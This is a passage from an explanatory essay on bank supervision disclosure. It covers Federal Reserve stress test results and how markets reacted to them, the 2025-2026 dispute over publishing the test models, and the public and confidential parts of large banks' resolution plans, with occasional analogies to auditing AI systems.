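Glasserman and Tangirala argue that the tests were becoming less informative. For the banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. They also compared the two recession scenarios of 2014 and found that the harsher one in effect produced the same pattern of losses on a larger scale. On average, a bank's loss rates in the milder scenario explained 96 percent of the variation in its loss rates in the harsher one. The scenarios could have differed more, since each specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, and one could have been worse for mortgages and the other for business loans. At Bank of America, losses on every type of loan were a little over 25 percent higher in the harsher scenario.

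These correlations exaggerate the problem somewhat. A bank ten times as large as another will lose far more dollars every year, and credit cards lose more than mortgages in almost any recession. But investors already know both of these things, so they learn little from a result that mainly confirms them.

Glasserman and Tangirala also found no significant relationship between the size of a bank's projected losses and the change in its share price. This is compatible with Flannery and colleagues' findings. If investors can predict most of a bank's losses, the total won't move the share price, but a small surprise or a decision about dividends still can. Flannery and colleagues reject the idea that the market's reaction had disappeared, since it was about as large in 2015 as in 2013.

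The length of the period studied can also affect the results. Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro (2015), in *March Madness in Wall Street*, measured the size of share price moves over a longer period around each release. Flannery and colleagues report that the paper found no significant effect on the size of the moves, and unusually high trading only in 2009 and 2012. A longer period can catch news that leaks early or takes time to understand, but it also includes more unrelated news. If a share's abnormal return has a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, random movement has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percent over three days and 3.3 percent over 11 days. An effect of less than 1 percent is therefore much easier to miss over 11 days.

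Predictable stress tests can make banks safer, because a bank that knows what the test will penalize can avoid it in advance. But banks may prepare only for the recession they expect the Federal Reserve to choose. Glasserman and Tangirala recommend more varied scenarios. AI auditors face the same choice when they decide whether to repeat last year's evaluations. Repeating them makes results easy to compare, but also makes the evaluations easy to prepare for.

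### News about dividends and news about resilience

Bank shares moved more than usual in March 2011, when the Federal Reserve published no results for individual banks. Investors could have been reacting to news about payouts. If the later reactions had the same cause, the studies would show only that shareholders care about dividends, not that they learned anything from the tests about the banks' ability to survive a recession.

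From 2013 to 2015, the Federal Reserve released the stress test results a week before it announced its decisions on banks' payouts. Share prices moved more after the results than after the decisions. This suggests the results themselves were informative, although investors could also have used them to guess the decisions.

In *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) used institutional features of the US tests and the reactions of different asset prices to separate news about future payouts from news about banks' resilience. Comparing assets can help because permission to pay a large dividend benefits shareholders but removes capital that protects lenders, whereas news that a bank is stronger than expected should benefit both. They concluded that investors valued the announcements for both kinds of news.

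### The pandemic results of June 2020

In February 2020, the Federal Reserve published that year's stress test scenario, in which unemployment peaked at 10 percent. By April, actual unemployment was 14.7 percent. The Federal Reserve therefore added an analysis of three possible paths for the pandemic economy. On June 19, Quarles announced that the Federal Reserve would publish bank-by-bank results for the February scenario but only combined results for the pandemic ones.

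He explained that there had been too little time and data for a full test. The Federal Reserve had started from the banks' accounts for December 2019 and made rough adjustments, such as assuming that every bank's corporate loans had grown by 12 percent in the first quarter. If one bank's loans had really grown by 2 percent and another's by 25 percent, results for each bank by name would have made the first look too weak and the second too strong. This was a good reason to be cautious about publishing them.

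The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz still objected. In Money and Banking's *An Open Letter to Randal K. Quarles, Federal Reserve Vice Chair* (2020), they wrote that "the point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure". They predicted that combined results would make people wonder which banks the Federal Reserve was protecting. They also predicted that the healthiest banks would publish their own results, leaving the others under suspicion. Three senators also wrote to the Federal Reserve, calling transparency about the results a "bedrock principle" of stress testing.

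The Federal Reserve kept to its plan. The table shows the lowest capital ratios in each scenario, from the Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020). The legal minimum was 4.5 percent.

| Scenario | Peak unemployment | All 33 banks combined | Bank at the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| February scenario | 10.0% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Fast recovery | 19.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
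| Slow recovery | 15.6% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Second wave of infections | 16.0% | 7.7% | 4.8% |

The assessment warned that several banks would approach the minimum in the two worst scenarios. It also mentioned that supervisors were watching certain unnamed banks whose forecasts were too optimistic or whose planning "has not been thoughtful".

Outsiders then tried to infer what the Federal Reserve had not published. Money and Banking's *Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress* concluded from a chart that eight of the 33 banks would fall below the 4.5 percent minimum in a second wave. The Federal Reserve's figures show only that about eight would fall to 4.8 percent or less, and outsiders could not tell how many of those would breach the minimum. The post also ranked 21 listed banks by a risk measure based on share prices and asked whether the lowest were the ones in trouble, but acknowledged that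 it couldn't know. Such a ranking could hurt a sound bank just as an inaccurate official result could, although people would probably give it less weight.

The Federal Reserve suspended share repurchases and limited dividends at all 33 banks, so it could protect the weakest without identifying them. Governor Lael Brainard opposed the decision, arguing in *Statement by Governor Brainard* (2020) that the banks should preserve their capital instead of paying it out. The public couldn't judge who was right about any particular bank, because it couldn't see which banks were near the minimum capital level.

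The secrecy was temporary. Schroeder reported for Reuters that the Federal Reserve planned to reveal each bank's performance in a second pandemic test, and the Fed released the second round of results on December 18.

Bouvard and colleagues' model supports publishing results for named banks in a crisis, but only because investors have stopped funding the average bank. In early 2020 customers were adding to their deposits, and the government was heavily supporting borrowers. On that reasoning, the Federal Reserve could wait for better data before naming banks. After a serious AI incident, an auditor with only rough results for several developers could likewise publish combined findings first and announce a date for publishing each developer's results.

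### When all 32 banks pass

All 32 banks passed the June 2026 test. Projected losses totaled $708 billion, including about $200 billion from credit cards, $160 billion from business loans and $75 billion from commercial property. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points in the test, to a low of 11.2 percent. A fall about five times as large would have brought it to the minimum of 4.5 percent.

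If every bank passes, a pass doesn't distinguish strong banks from weak ones. In the earlier formula for the probability that a passing bank is weak, q is 100 percent, so a pass doesn't change that probability. Either none of the banks is weak or the test can't detect the weak ones, and readers can't tell which from the pass rate alone. They have to look at each bank's projected capital ratios and losses, which still differ. For the same reason, an AI auditor whose clients all pass would tell the public more by publishing how close each one came to failing.

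The banks' combined capital fell less in the 2026 test than in 2025, when it fell 1.8 points, but the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the two results aren't fully comparable because only 22 banks took part in 2025. The scenario had also changed. Loan losses were higher in 2026, and the smaller fall in capital came mainly from higher projected interest income, partly because the banks had been earning more and partly because interest rates fell less in the new scenario. Since rates fell in both scenarios, a bank that would suffer if they rose sharply could pass either test easily.

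The Federal Reserve announced in February that, unusually, the 2026 results would not change any bank's capital requirement. Researchers could therefore check whether share prices still moved on the results. If prices moved, investors were probably learning about the banks' resilience, although some may have been guessing at the requirements for 2027.

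## The dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's test models

The Federal Reserve publishes each large bank's stress test results, but it kept most details of the models behind them secret until October 2025. Publishing the models is a separate question from publishing the results. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the new rules on releasing the models, still wants each bank's results published.

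### What banks could see before 2025

The models behind a stress test are equations that turn the scenario's figures for unemployment, house prices and so on, together with a bank's own data, into losses and income. An invented model for credit card loans might be

loss rate (%) = 2 + 0.6 × rise in unemployment − 0.01 × (average credit score − 700)

If unemployment rose by 5.5 points, a bank whose customers have an average score of 700 would lose 5.3 percent, and one whose customers average 750 would lose 4.8 percent.

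Until 2019 the Federal Reserve described its models only broadly. It then began to release more information about certain equations and key variables, and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, as the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams explain in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Duke University, 2020). In the invented example, banks would have learned that unemployment and credit scores matter, but not the values 0.6 and 0.01.

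Banks saw each year's scenario by mid-February, but nobody outside the Federal Reserve could comment on a draft. Banks also couldn't improve their results by rearranging their loans after seeing the scenario, because the test used their balance sheets from the previous December 31.

The missing coefficients can have a large effect on how much capital a bank must hold. According to the staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a bank's stress capital buffer equals the fall in its capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a buffer above the minimum, a coefficient that raises projected losses by 0.2 percent of those assets adds $1 billion to the capital it must hold.

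### Preparing for the test instead of the recession

Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure of the models would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". For example, a hypothetical model might include credit scores but ignore a borrower's other debts. A bank that knew this could lend at high interest rates to people with good scores and heavy debts, which would raise its risk but not its projected losses. If all the large banks did this, they would also suffer losses at the same time.

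*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) reports that in the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. Suppose a bank pays $20 million for three months of protection that would pay $3 billion in a crash. The test would credit the bank with the $3 billion. But as a real recession began, the price of renewing the contract would rise sharply, and the bank might have no protection by the time its loans went bad. Barr says these hedges reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks, until supervisors dealt with the problem.

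Those banks didn't have the Federal Reserve's equations and only had to guess that the scenario would include a deep recession. The episode shows that banks will exploit a predictable test and that keeping the models secret doesn't entirely stop them.

Flannery and colleagues found no consistent sign of distorted lending after the earlier stress tests. But banks didn't know the models' coefficients then, so this finding doesn't show how much they would game the tests if the Federal Reserve published its models in full.

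AI developers face a similar problem when questions from a published test leak into a model's training data, because a high score may then reflect memory more than ability.

### When secrecy makes a bank too cautious

Secrecy can also discourage loans that would be good for the economy. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyzes the choice between these two problems. The example here uses invented numbers and is adapted from their 2020 draft.

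A bank can put $100 million into a safe asset that keeps its value or into a risky one. The risky asset pays $200 million in normal times and less in a crisis, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. Whatever that value is, the bank expects to gain by choosing the risky asset. But if it chooses that asset and a crisis comes, it runs short of cash, which costs the rest of society $350 million. That is an expected cost of $70 million, so society benefits only if the asset would be worth at least $50 million in a crisis.

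The regulator's model gives an imperfect estimate of this crisis value, and the bank passes if the estimate is above a threshold. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and also suffers a cost c, perhaps because its share price falls. If the bank doesn't know the estimate, it buys the risky asset when

chance of passing × bank's gain > chance of failing × c

Let c be $60 million. The table shows three possible risky assets.

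| Value in a crisis ($ million) | Bank's expected gain ($ million) | Society's expected gain ($ million) | Chance of passing a strict test | Chance of passing an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 | −6 | 10% | 30% |
| 60 | 72 | 2 | 40% | 70% |
| 90 | 78 | 8 | 80% | 95% |

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys any asset that will pass. Under the strict test, the bank buys the worst asset 10 percent of the time, knowing that the regulator has overestimated it. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank avoids the worst asset, because a 10 percent chance of gaining $64 million doesn't justify a 90 percent chance of losing $60 million. But the bank also avoids the middle asset, which would have benefited society.

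The regulator can solve this by making the secret test easier. The bank then buys the middle asset and still avoids the worst one. If the three assets are equally likely, society's average gain is as follows.

| | Estimate revealed ($ million) | Estimate secret ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Easier test | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Leitner and Williams prove that complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure if the regulator can set the threshold freely, which it may not be able to do if banks differ. A bank that would lose only $15 million by failing would buy the worst asset under the easier test, because a 30 percent chance of gaining $64 million would be worth the risk. A strict test would stop that bank but frighten the more cautious one. If banks differ enough and all face the same threshold, disclosure is better.

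Sometimes it is best for the regulator to tell the bank only whether its estimate is above some cutoff. A bank told that the estimate is below the cutoff will probably avoid the asset, while one told that it is above may buy the asset even if it knows the asset is bad. This partial disclosure works best when a bank has a strong appetite for risk or loses little by failing. Secrecy alone would deter such a bank only if the test were so hard that many good assets failed too. When a bank has a lot to lose by failing, an easy test and complete secrecy work better.

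The Federal Reserve's hypothetical loan portfolios are another kind of partial disclosure. Leitner and Williams warn that banks may favor loans like those in the portfolios, because they know how the test will treat such loans, and so end up with similar risks.

Leitner and Williams's analysis doesn't settle the American dispute. Since 2020, a bad result has raised a bank's capital requirement instead of making the bank fail the test, although a bank that can't predict its requirement might still turn down a good loan. Leitner and Williams also assume that the regulator's model is accurate, so they leave out any errors that outsiders might find. And in their analysis it makes no difference whether the regulator reveals the model only to the bank or to everyone, so they also leave out the benefits of public accountability.

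### A lawsuit and a proposal to publish everything

On December 24, 2024, the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, and four other trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in federal court in Ohio. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* (2024), they argued that the Fed was using the tests to set capital requirements without the notice and comment required by the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that law, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it.

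The day before, the Federal Reserve had announced that it would propose disclosing its models and draft scenarios, Banking Dive reported. The court paused the case to give the Federal Reserve time, and in October 2025 both sides asked for another extension, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Federal Reserve had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

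The Federal Reserve (2025) published its proposals on October 24. According to Aiken and colleagues' memo, it would release every model's equations, variables and coefficients each year, along with the model's assumptions, its limitations and the alternatives that staff had considered. It would also ask for comments on each year's scenario and on any "material" model change, meaning one that could move a single bank's capital ratio after stress by 0.2 percentage points, or move the banks' ratios by an average of 0.1 points.

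The timetable would prevent banks from adjusting to a draft scenario, because the Federal Reserve would publish the draft around October 15 and apply it to balance sheets from September 30. But the Federal Reserve also proposed detailed guides to how it designs scenarios, which would help banks prepare earlier. For example, share prices in the scenario would fall by 50 percent plus half of any rise over the past year, with a maximum fall of 60 percent. After a year in which shares rose 12 percent, a bank could expect a 56 percent fall before it saw any draft, and would know what size of crash a macro hedge had to cover.

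The proposals also changed the models. Staff estimated that the changes to the models and market shocks would have lowered buffers by an average of 0.41 percentage points in the 2024 test and 0.05 points in the 2025 test. They called the combined effect negligible. For the bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, though, the 2024 reduction would lower required capital by about $2 billion.

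### The freeze of February 2026

On February 4, 2026, the Federal Reserve finalized that year's scenario and voted to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks*, 2026). It generally used the 2025 models for the 2026 test (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026).

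The freeze also reduced the incentive to game the 2026 test. The Federal Reserve had published the draft scenario in October 2025 and the test started from the end of the year, so banks had about two months to adjust, but doing so couldn't lower their 2026 requirements. They also couldn't benefit from the good results in June. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that combined capital fell by the least since the 2020 reform.

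The Federal Reserve received only five comments on the draft scenario, according to its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). One commenter called the scenario too severe and implausible. Another could not reproduce some of the Federal Reserve's figures from the published documentation. Outside experts had complained in 2009 that nobody could replicate the first US test, and a large release of documents had evidently not fully solved the problem.

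### The case for publishing the models

Supporters of publication argue that a bank should be able to work out why it has to hold a certain amount of capital. Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still get an unexpectedly bad and costly result. If they can calculate how a new business would affect their buffers, they can plan their capital and lending better. Bowman said that public feedback should improve the "transparency, effectiveness, and fairness of our models", quoted in regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

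Aiken and colleagues expected academics and analysts to find ways to improve the models, although the scenario drew only five comments. Publishing a coefficient at least lets outsiders point out errors in it. If the Federal Reserve overestimates losses on a type of loan, banks that make such loans have a strong reason to prove it.

Bowman also expects publication to strengthen market discipline, according to Hintze (2026). This argument seems weaker, because calculating a bank's losses requires both the equations and the detailed loan data that the bank gives the Federal Reserve. The bank has both, but investors get only the equations and much less detailed data. In 2011, the European Banking Authority instead published banks' exposures so that anyone could apply a harsher scenario to them. If the aim is to inform investors, detailed exposures would probably help more than equations.

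### The case against publishing the models

Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He fears that banks will game the test, and that they will neglect their own risk management and keep less capital above their requirements once the results become predictable. In their memo, Aiken and colleagues acknowledged some of the dangers, including a "model monoculture" and the possibility that risks could build up in areas the test treats lightly while the Federal Reserve waits to change its models.

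Barr's example of such delay is the supervisory stress test of the giant mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Before the financial crisis, the test became formulaic and missed the companies' growing risks. Under the timetable in Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*, the Federal Reserve would have to ask for comments on a material model change, respond to them and publish its decision by May 15. If it discovered a new risk in April, it would probably have to wait another year to change its models. But the old system was slow too, because the Federal Reserve phased in material changes over two years.

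Barr also predicts a "one-way ratchet" in which banks object when a model overestimates their losses but keep quiet when it underestimates them, so the models gradually become more lenient. The Federal Reserve's first round of comments gave little sign of this. Between the draft and final scenarios, the assumed fall in commercial property prices changed from 40 to 39 percent, and the assumed fall in house prices from 29 to 30 percent. But banks had little reason to contest that scenario because their buffers were frozen. Comments on the models that set their next requirements will be a better test of his prediction.

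In April 2026 Maxine Waters and Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrats on the House and Senate banking committees, accused the Federal Reserve of fulfilling "Wall Street's wish list". ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional Democrats accuse Fed of ‘gutting’ stress tests* (2026) reported their argument that "volatility and unpredictability are key features of stress testing", because banks won't know the details of a real crisis in advance either. This is a good argument for varying the scenario but a less convincing one for keeping the models' coefficients secret, since an error in a coefficient makes a bank's capital requirement unpredictable and the bank learns nothing about crises from it.

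The Federal Reserve could therefore publish the models and keep the scenario unpredictable. Banks would know how the test treats each kind of loan but not whether the next test's hypothetical recession would hit house prices, interest rates or corporate debt hardest. They could still exploit risks that the equations omit, such as the credit card customers' other debts.

### The final rules and Barr's alternative

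On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the final rules are largely the same as the proposals. The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on the scenario and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks, and only the larger loss will count, which should make cheap hedges harder to design.

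From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's two latest results when it sets the buffer. It expects the reforms to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would do this if a bank's results in different years were unrelated, because the average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. But averaging also makes the buffer respond more slowly to new risks. If a bank takes on riskier loans and its projected fall in capital rises from 3 to 5 percentage points, its buffer rises by only 1 point in the first year.

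The banks' trade groups welcomed the rules, while Barr said they would significantly weaken the tests and banks' resilience. When the Federal Reserve adopted the rules, it also asked for comments on how to improve the models' projections of banks' noninterest income, such as fees.

Barr would rather stop using the test to set binding capital requirements and fix the buffers by regulation instead, at 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for most of the smaller tested banks and higher for the largest banks with a lot of trading. He thinks this would remove the legal case for publishing the models, since they would no longer determine what banks must do. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models secret, change them quickly, run several scenarios and still publish each bank's results. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants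 to use the test as a flexible supervisory tool rather than to set capital requirements.

Barr's plan would keep the test flexible, but it would also give banks less reason to care about the result. In Leitner and Williams's example, secrecy deters a bank from buying bad assets only because failing the test hurts the bank. Without a capital requirement tied to the result, the harm would depend on how investors reacted and what supervisors demanded in private.

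## The public and confidential parts of bank resolution plans

A stress test estimates whether a large bank would survive a recession. A resolution plan, or living will, assumes that the bank has failed and describes how to sell it, shrink it or close it without a government rescue. Supervisors publish a summary of each large bank's plan and keep the rest confidential. They also publish their own letters about the plans' weaknesses.

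Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to submit resolution plans. Each plan must show how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without serious harm to US financial stability. The current rule, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required* (2019), applies to companies with at least $250 billion in assets, to the banks that regulators consider most important to the financial system, and to some others with at least $100 billion whose business is particularly risky. The eight largest and most complex US banks file every two years, and the others every three. Larkmoor, with $9 billion in assets, doesn't have to file.

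### What the rule requires in each section

The public section is an executive summary. It must cover the items listed in the rule, but only "to the extent material to an understanding" of the company's business. The table compares some of those items with what a full plan must contain.

| Subject | Public section | Full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Assets, liabilities, capital and major funding sources, for the whole company or by segment | How the company works out who holds the collateral it has pledged, and where |
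| Trading | A description of derivatives and hedging | How the company books trades and sets exposure limits |
| Trading partners | No requirement | The major ones, and whether the failure of each could bring the company down |
| Payment systems | A list of the important ones it belongs to | Which subsidiaries and operations depend on each |
| Computer systems | A description of the important ones | A detailed inventory, with gaps, weaknesses and dates for fixing them |

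The public section also names the main subsidiaries, senior officers and supervisors, and describes the resolution strategy "at a high level", including the range of possible buyers. Foreign banks with limited US operations can file a reduced plan, whose public section doesn't have to include balance sheet figures.

### What a reader learns about JPMorganChase

JPMorganChase (2025) published a public section of more than 100 pages with its July 2025 plan. The section clearly explains the strategy, in which only the parent company would go bankrupt while the bank and other subsidiaries kept operating.

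The plan assumes that the company suffers huge losses and withdrawals within 30 days. Before its cash runs out, the parent transfers nearly all its remaining assets to an intermediate company with no outside debt, which uses them to support the subsidiaries. The parent then files for bankruptcy and asks the court to let it transfer the subsidiaries to a new company, owned by a trust for the parent's creditors. It requests a decision within 48 hours or by 5 p.m. on the first business day, whichever is later. Nearly 5,000 branches stay open in the meantime. Afterwards the trust can sell shares in the new company, give them to the creditors, or sell more of the businesses.

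The public section also reports that, at the end of 2024, JPMorganChase had about $834 billion of high-quality liquid assets, such as central bank reserves and Treasury bonds, and $547 billion of equity and long-term debt that could absorb losses. The company has identified 21 businesses it could sell and assumes it would sell five, including asset management and its car loans. Its main bank's assets would shrink by about 45 percent, and the assets of its securities dealers would shrink by more than 85 percent on average.

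The parent's bondholders therefore learn that the strategy would impose losses on them to protect depositors and other customers of the subsidiaries. If they believe it, they should charge a riskier parent more to borrow. Expectations of a government rescue weaken this market discipline.

### What the public section leaves out

The reader can't tell how close JPMorganChase might come to running out of money. The company calculates the cash that each main subsidiary would need after the parent's bankruptcy as

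minimum liquidity = cash needed for daily operations + peak cumulative net outflow

Suppose a subsidiary needs $10 billion for daily operations. Its net outflow is $40 billion in the first week and $30 billion in the second, and $20 billion returns in the third. The cumulative outflow peaks at $70 billion, so the subsidiary needs $80 billion. If it has only $65 billion, the intermediate company must supply the other $15 billion. JPMorganChase describes this method but gives no amounts for its actual subsidiaries. Readers therefore can't subtract the company's needs from the $834 billion total, which makes the total hard to interpret.

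The public part of JPMorganChase's plan describes the losses in its failure scenario as "extraordinary and severe" but gives no figure. The scenario takes place during the harsh recession used in the Federal Reserve's stress test, for which the Fed publishes each large bank's projected losses. Outsiders can therefore see the recession's projected effect on the bank, but not the size of the extra losses that make the bank fail in the scenario.

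The company also describes its triggers, the levels of capital and liquidity at which managers and directors must take specified steps, up to a vote on bankruptcy. It keeps the levels themselves secret, for good reason. If lenders knew that the directors would meet to consider bankruptcy when liquid assets fell to, say, $400 billion, they would try to withdraw their money at $450 billion, and their withdrawals would cause the meeting. But the strategy works only if the parent files for bankruptcy early enough, so outsiders have to trust that the company and its supervisors chose the right levels.

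Some other omissions protect the plan from people who might try to obstruct it. JPMorganChase has analyzed how creditors could challenge the transfer of money to the subsidiaries, and says publicly that such challenges "would be without merit". Publishing the full analysis would show creditors which arguments the company fears most. Publishing a list of weaknesses in its computer systems would help attackers, as would publishing some details of an AI developer's emergency plan.

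These reasons don't explain every omission. JPMorganChase raised its estimate of withdrawals in a crisis after studying the bank failures of 2023, but its account of the change omits the size of the increase. Investors could use a single percentage for the whole company to judge how seriously it took those failures, and that figure would be much less useful than a trigger to someone planning to withdraw money. The public section also describes many tests of the plan without identifying which went badly. It is a good guide to the strategy, but it gives a skeptical reader little to check the company's conclusion that the plan is "credible" against.

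### Asking for the confidential section

The rule doesn't guarantee that the confidential section stays secret. A journalist could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agencies would decide whether an exemption applied. The company can ask them to withhold commercial information, and they may also be able to use the exemption for bank examination material. Under the rule, submitting a plan also doesn't waive any legal privilege that protects its contents. A request for triggers or funding needs would therefore probably fail, although the agencies might have to justify withholding an old organization chart.

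A bondholder who read the whole plan would gain no new rights under the rule. A bankruptcy court doesn't have to follow the plan, and the rule doesn't give private parties a right to sue over it. The plan is a company's forecast of what it would do, and the court or the creditors might do something else.

### Deficiencies and shortcomings

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan together and can formally cite it for deficiencies or shortcomings. A deficiency is a weakness that could undermine the plan's feasibility. A shortcoming is a weakness or gap that raises questions about feasibility but that the agencies don't both consider a deficiency.

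A company with a deficiency normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan. If it misses the deadline or the revision is inadequate, the agencies can impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements, or restrict the company's growth and activities. After two more years without an adequate plan, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

A shortcoming carries no immediate penalty. The company has to explain or fix it by its next plan, and if it doesn't, the agencies may call it a deficiency. They can also suggest improvements without using either label.

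The FDIC and the Federal Reserve must agree before a weakness in a bank's plan counts as a deficiency. If the FDIC thinks the plan could fail and the Federal Reserve thinks it only has a gap, the official result is a shortcoming, the milder finding. Investors can't tell from that label whether the agencies disagreed.

### From unpublished standards to regular letters

The agencies' first rule on resolution plans, from November 2011, did not define either label, so banks could not learn from it how serious a problem had to be to count as a deficiency. The agencies published definitions in April 2016, in a statement that also covered their decisions about particular companies, and added the definitions to the rule in 2019 after inviting public comments.

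The table shows the main findings since 2018.

| Date of findings | Plans | What the agencies found |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Four foreign banks, July 2018 | Shortcomings at Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS |
| December 2019 | Eight largest US banks, 2019 | No deficiencies |
| November 2022 | Eight largest US banks, 2021 | A shortcoming at Citigroup, and improvements for all eight to make |
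| June 2024 | Eight largest US banks, 2023 | Weaknesses related to derivatives at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorganChase |
| May 2026 | Eight US and 56 foreign banks, July 2025 | No deficiencies or shortcomings |
| September 2026 | 15 banks, October 2025 | No deficiencies, but doubts about American Express |

The 2019 result comes from ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Find No Deficiencies in Largest Banks' 'Living Wills'* (2019). The 2022 criticism of Citigroup was only partly new. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said it was consistent with a cease-and-desist order that his agency had issued against Citibank in October 2020 (OCC, 2022). Investors who had read that order already knew that Citibank had extensive problems to fix.

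The 2024 finding about JPMorganChase was more specific. The agencies wanted the bank to update its forecasts faster when market conditions changed, including its model of how it would wind down its derivatives. They also asked it to test the plan better and to be able to break down its derivatives by trading partner. In the public section of its 2025 plan, JPMorganChase acknowledged the shortcoming and described its repairs. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that all four banks had dealt with their derivatives weaknesses.

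Readers can thus follow a problem from criticism to repair, which is impossible with an MRA. But they can't inspect the new model or its test results, so they have to accept the agencies' judgment that it works.

The letters also arrive late. The rule gives the agencies 12 months to send them, with extra time in extenuating circumstances. The 2022 findings came almost 17 months after the plans were due. By May 2026, the balance sheet figures in JPMorganChase's public section were also nearly 17 months old. This information becomes outdated, as did the examination ratings that Hirtle and Lopez studied. A bank's legal structure probably changes more slowly than its loans do, but its funding can change much faster.

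### The letters of September 2026

On October 23, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) released public summaries of 15 resolution plans filed that month, five from US banks and ten from foreign banks. The agencies published letters to 15 banks about plans from that round on September 29, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026).

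The agencies found no deficiencies in any of the 15 plans. But they had doubts about whether American Express's plan was feasible, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*. The number of deficiencies alone would not have revealed those doubts.

The American Express letter also shows that supervisors are willing to publish criticism of a named bank's plan. Such criticism may alarm depositors less than a bad CAMELS rating would, because it concerns how hard the bank would be to wind up after a failure and does not directly address how likely the bank is to fail.

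### Whether publication has any effect

There is little evidence on whether investors respond to the letters, and it would be hard to collect. An event study of the 2024 findings would cover only four criticized banks. If each bank's abnormal return has a daily standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the returns are independent, their average would have to be about 1 point from zero to be statistically significant. If the returns have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for four large banks that all trade derivatives, the average would have to be about 1.5 points from zero. A criticism of a forecasting model is unlikely to move share prices that much.

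Researchers could study borrowing costs over a longer period instead. If living wills persuade bondholders that the government won't rescue a bank, its parent company should pay more to borrow. But higher costs would not show that publication caused the increase, because bondholders might be reacting to the existence of the plans, to changes the banks made in private, or to other rules adopted since the financial crisis.

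The four criticized banks fixed their weaknesses within two years. This fits the idea that publicity makes banks act, but these banks also knew that an unresolved shortcoming could become a deficiency, with legal penalties. They would have had that incentive even if the letters had been secret.

The letters provide slightly better evidence about the danger of runs. JPMorganChase still had $834 billion of liquid assets six months after the agencies found its shortcoming. This suggests that supervisors can criticize a strong bank's plan by name without frightening its creditors away. It is little evidence about a weak bank, whose depositors might withdraw their money after any official criticism.

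### The proposal to end some public sections

The Federal Reserve (2025) and FDIC released summaries of 64 plans in August 2025 and said they required the public sections "to foster transparency". The FDIC also released public sections of separate plans from 12 large insured banks. It requires these plans under its own rule because it would have to take over an insured bank that failed.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed abolishing the public sections of those separate plans. The banks would submit only a confidential filing, with less than half the content the FDIC now requires, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*. The FDIC would also stop assessing whether the plans are credible and would raise the size threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets (Orrick 2026). It has already excused banks from filing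 in October 2026 and in 2027.

The FDIC wants to concentrate on the information that would help it most in handling a failure. A public summary adds little for this purpose, since the FDIC can read the confidential filing. Without the summary, outsiders would lose more than the FDIC would. A bank with $150 billion of assets may be too small and simple to need a plan under Dodd-Frank, so the public section of its FDIC plan may be the only official document where its uninsured depositors can read how it might be resolved.

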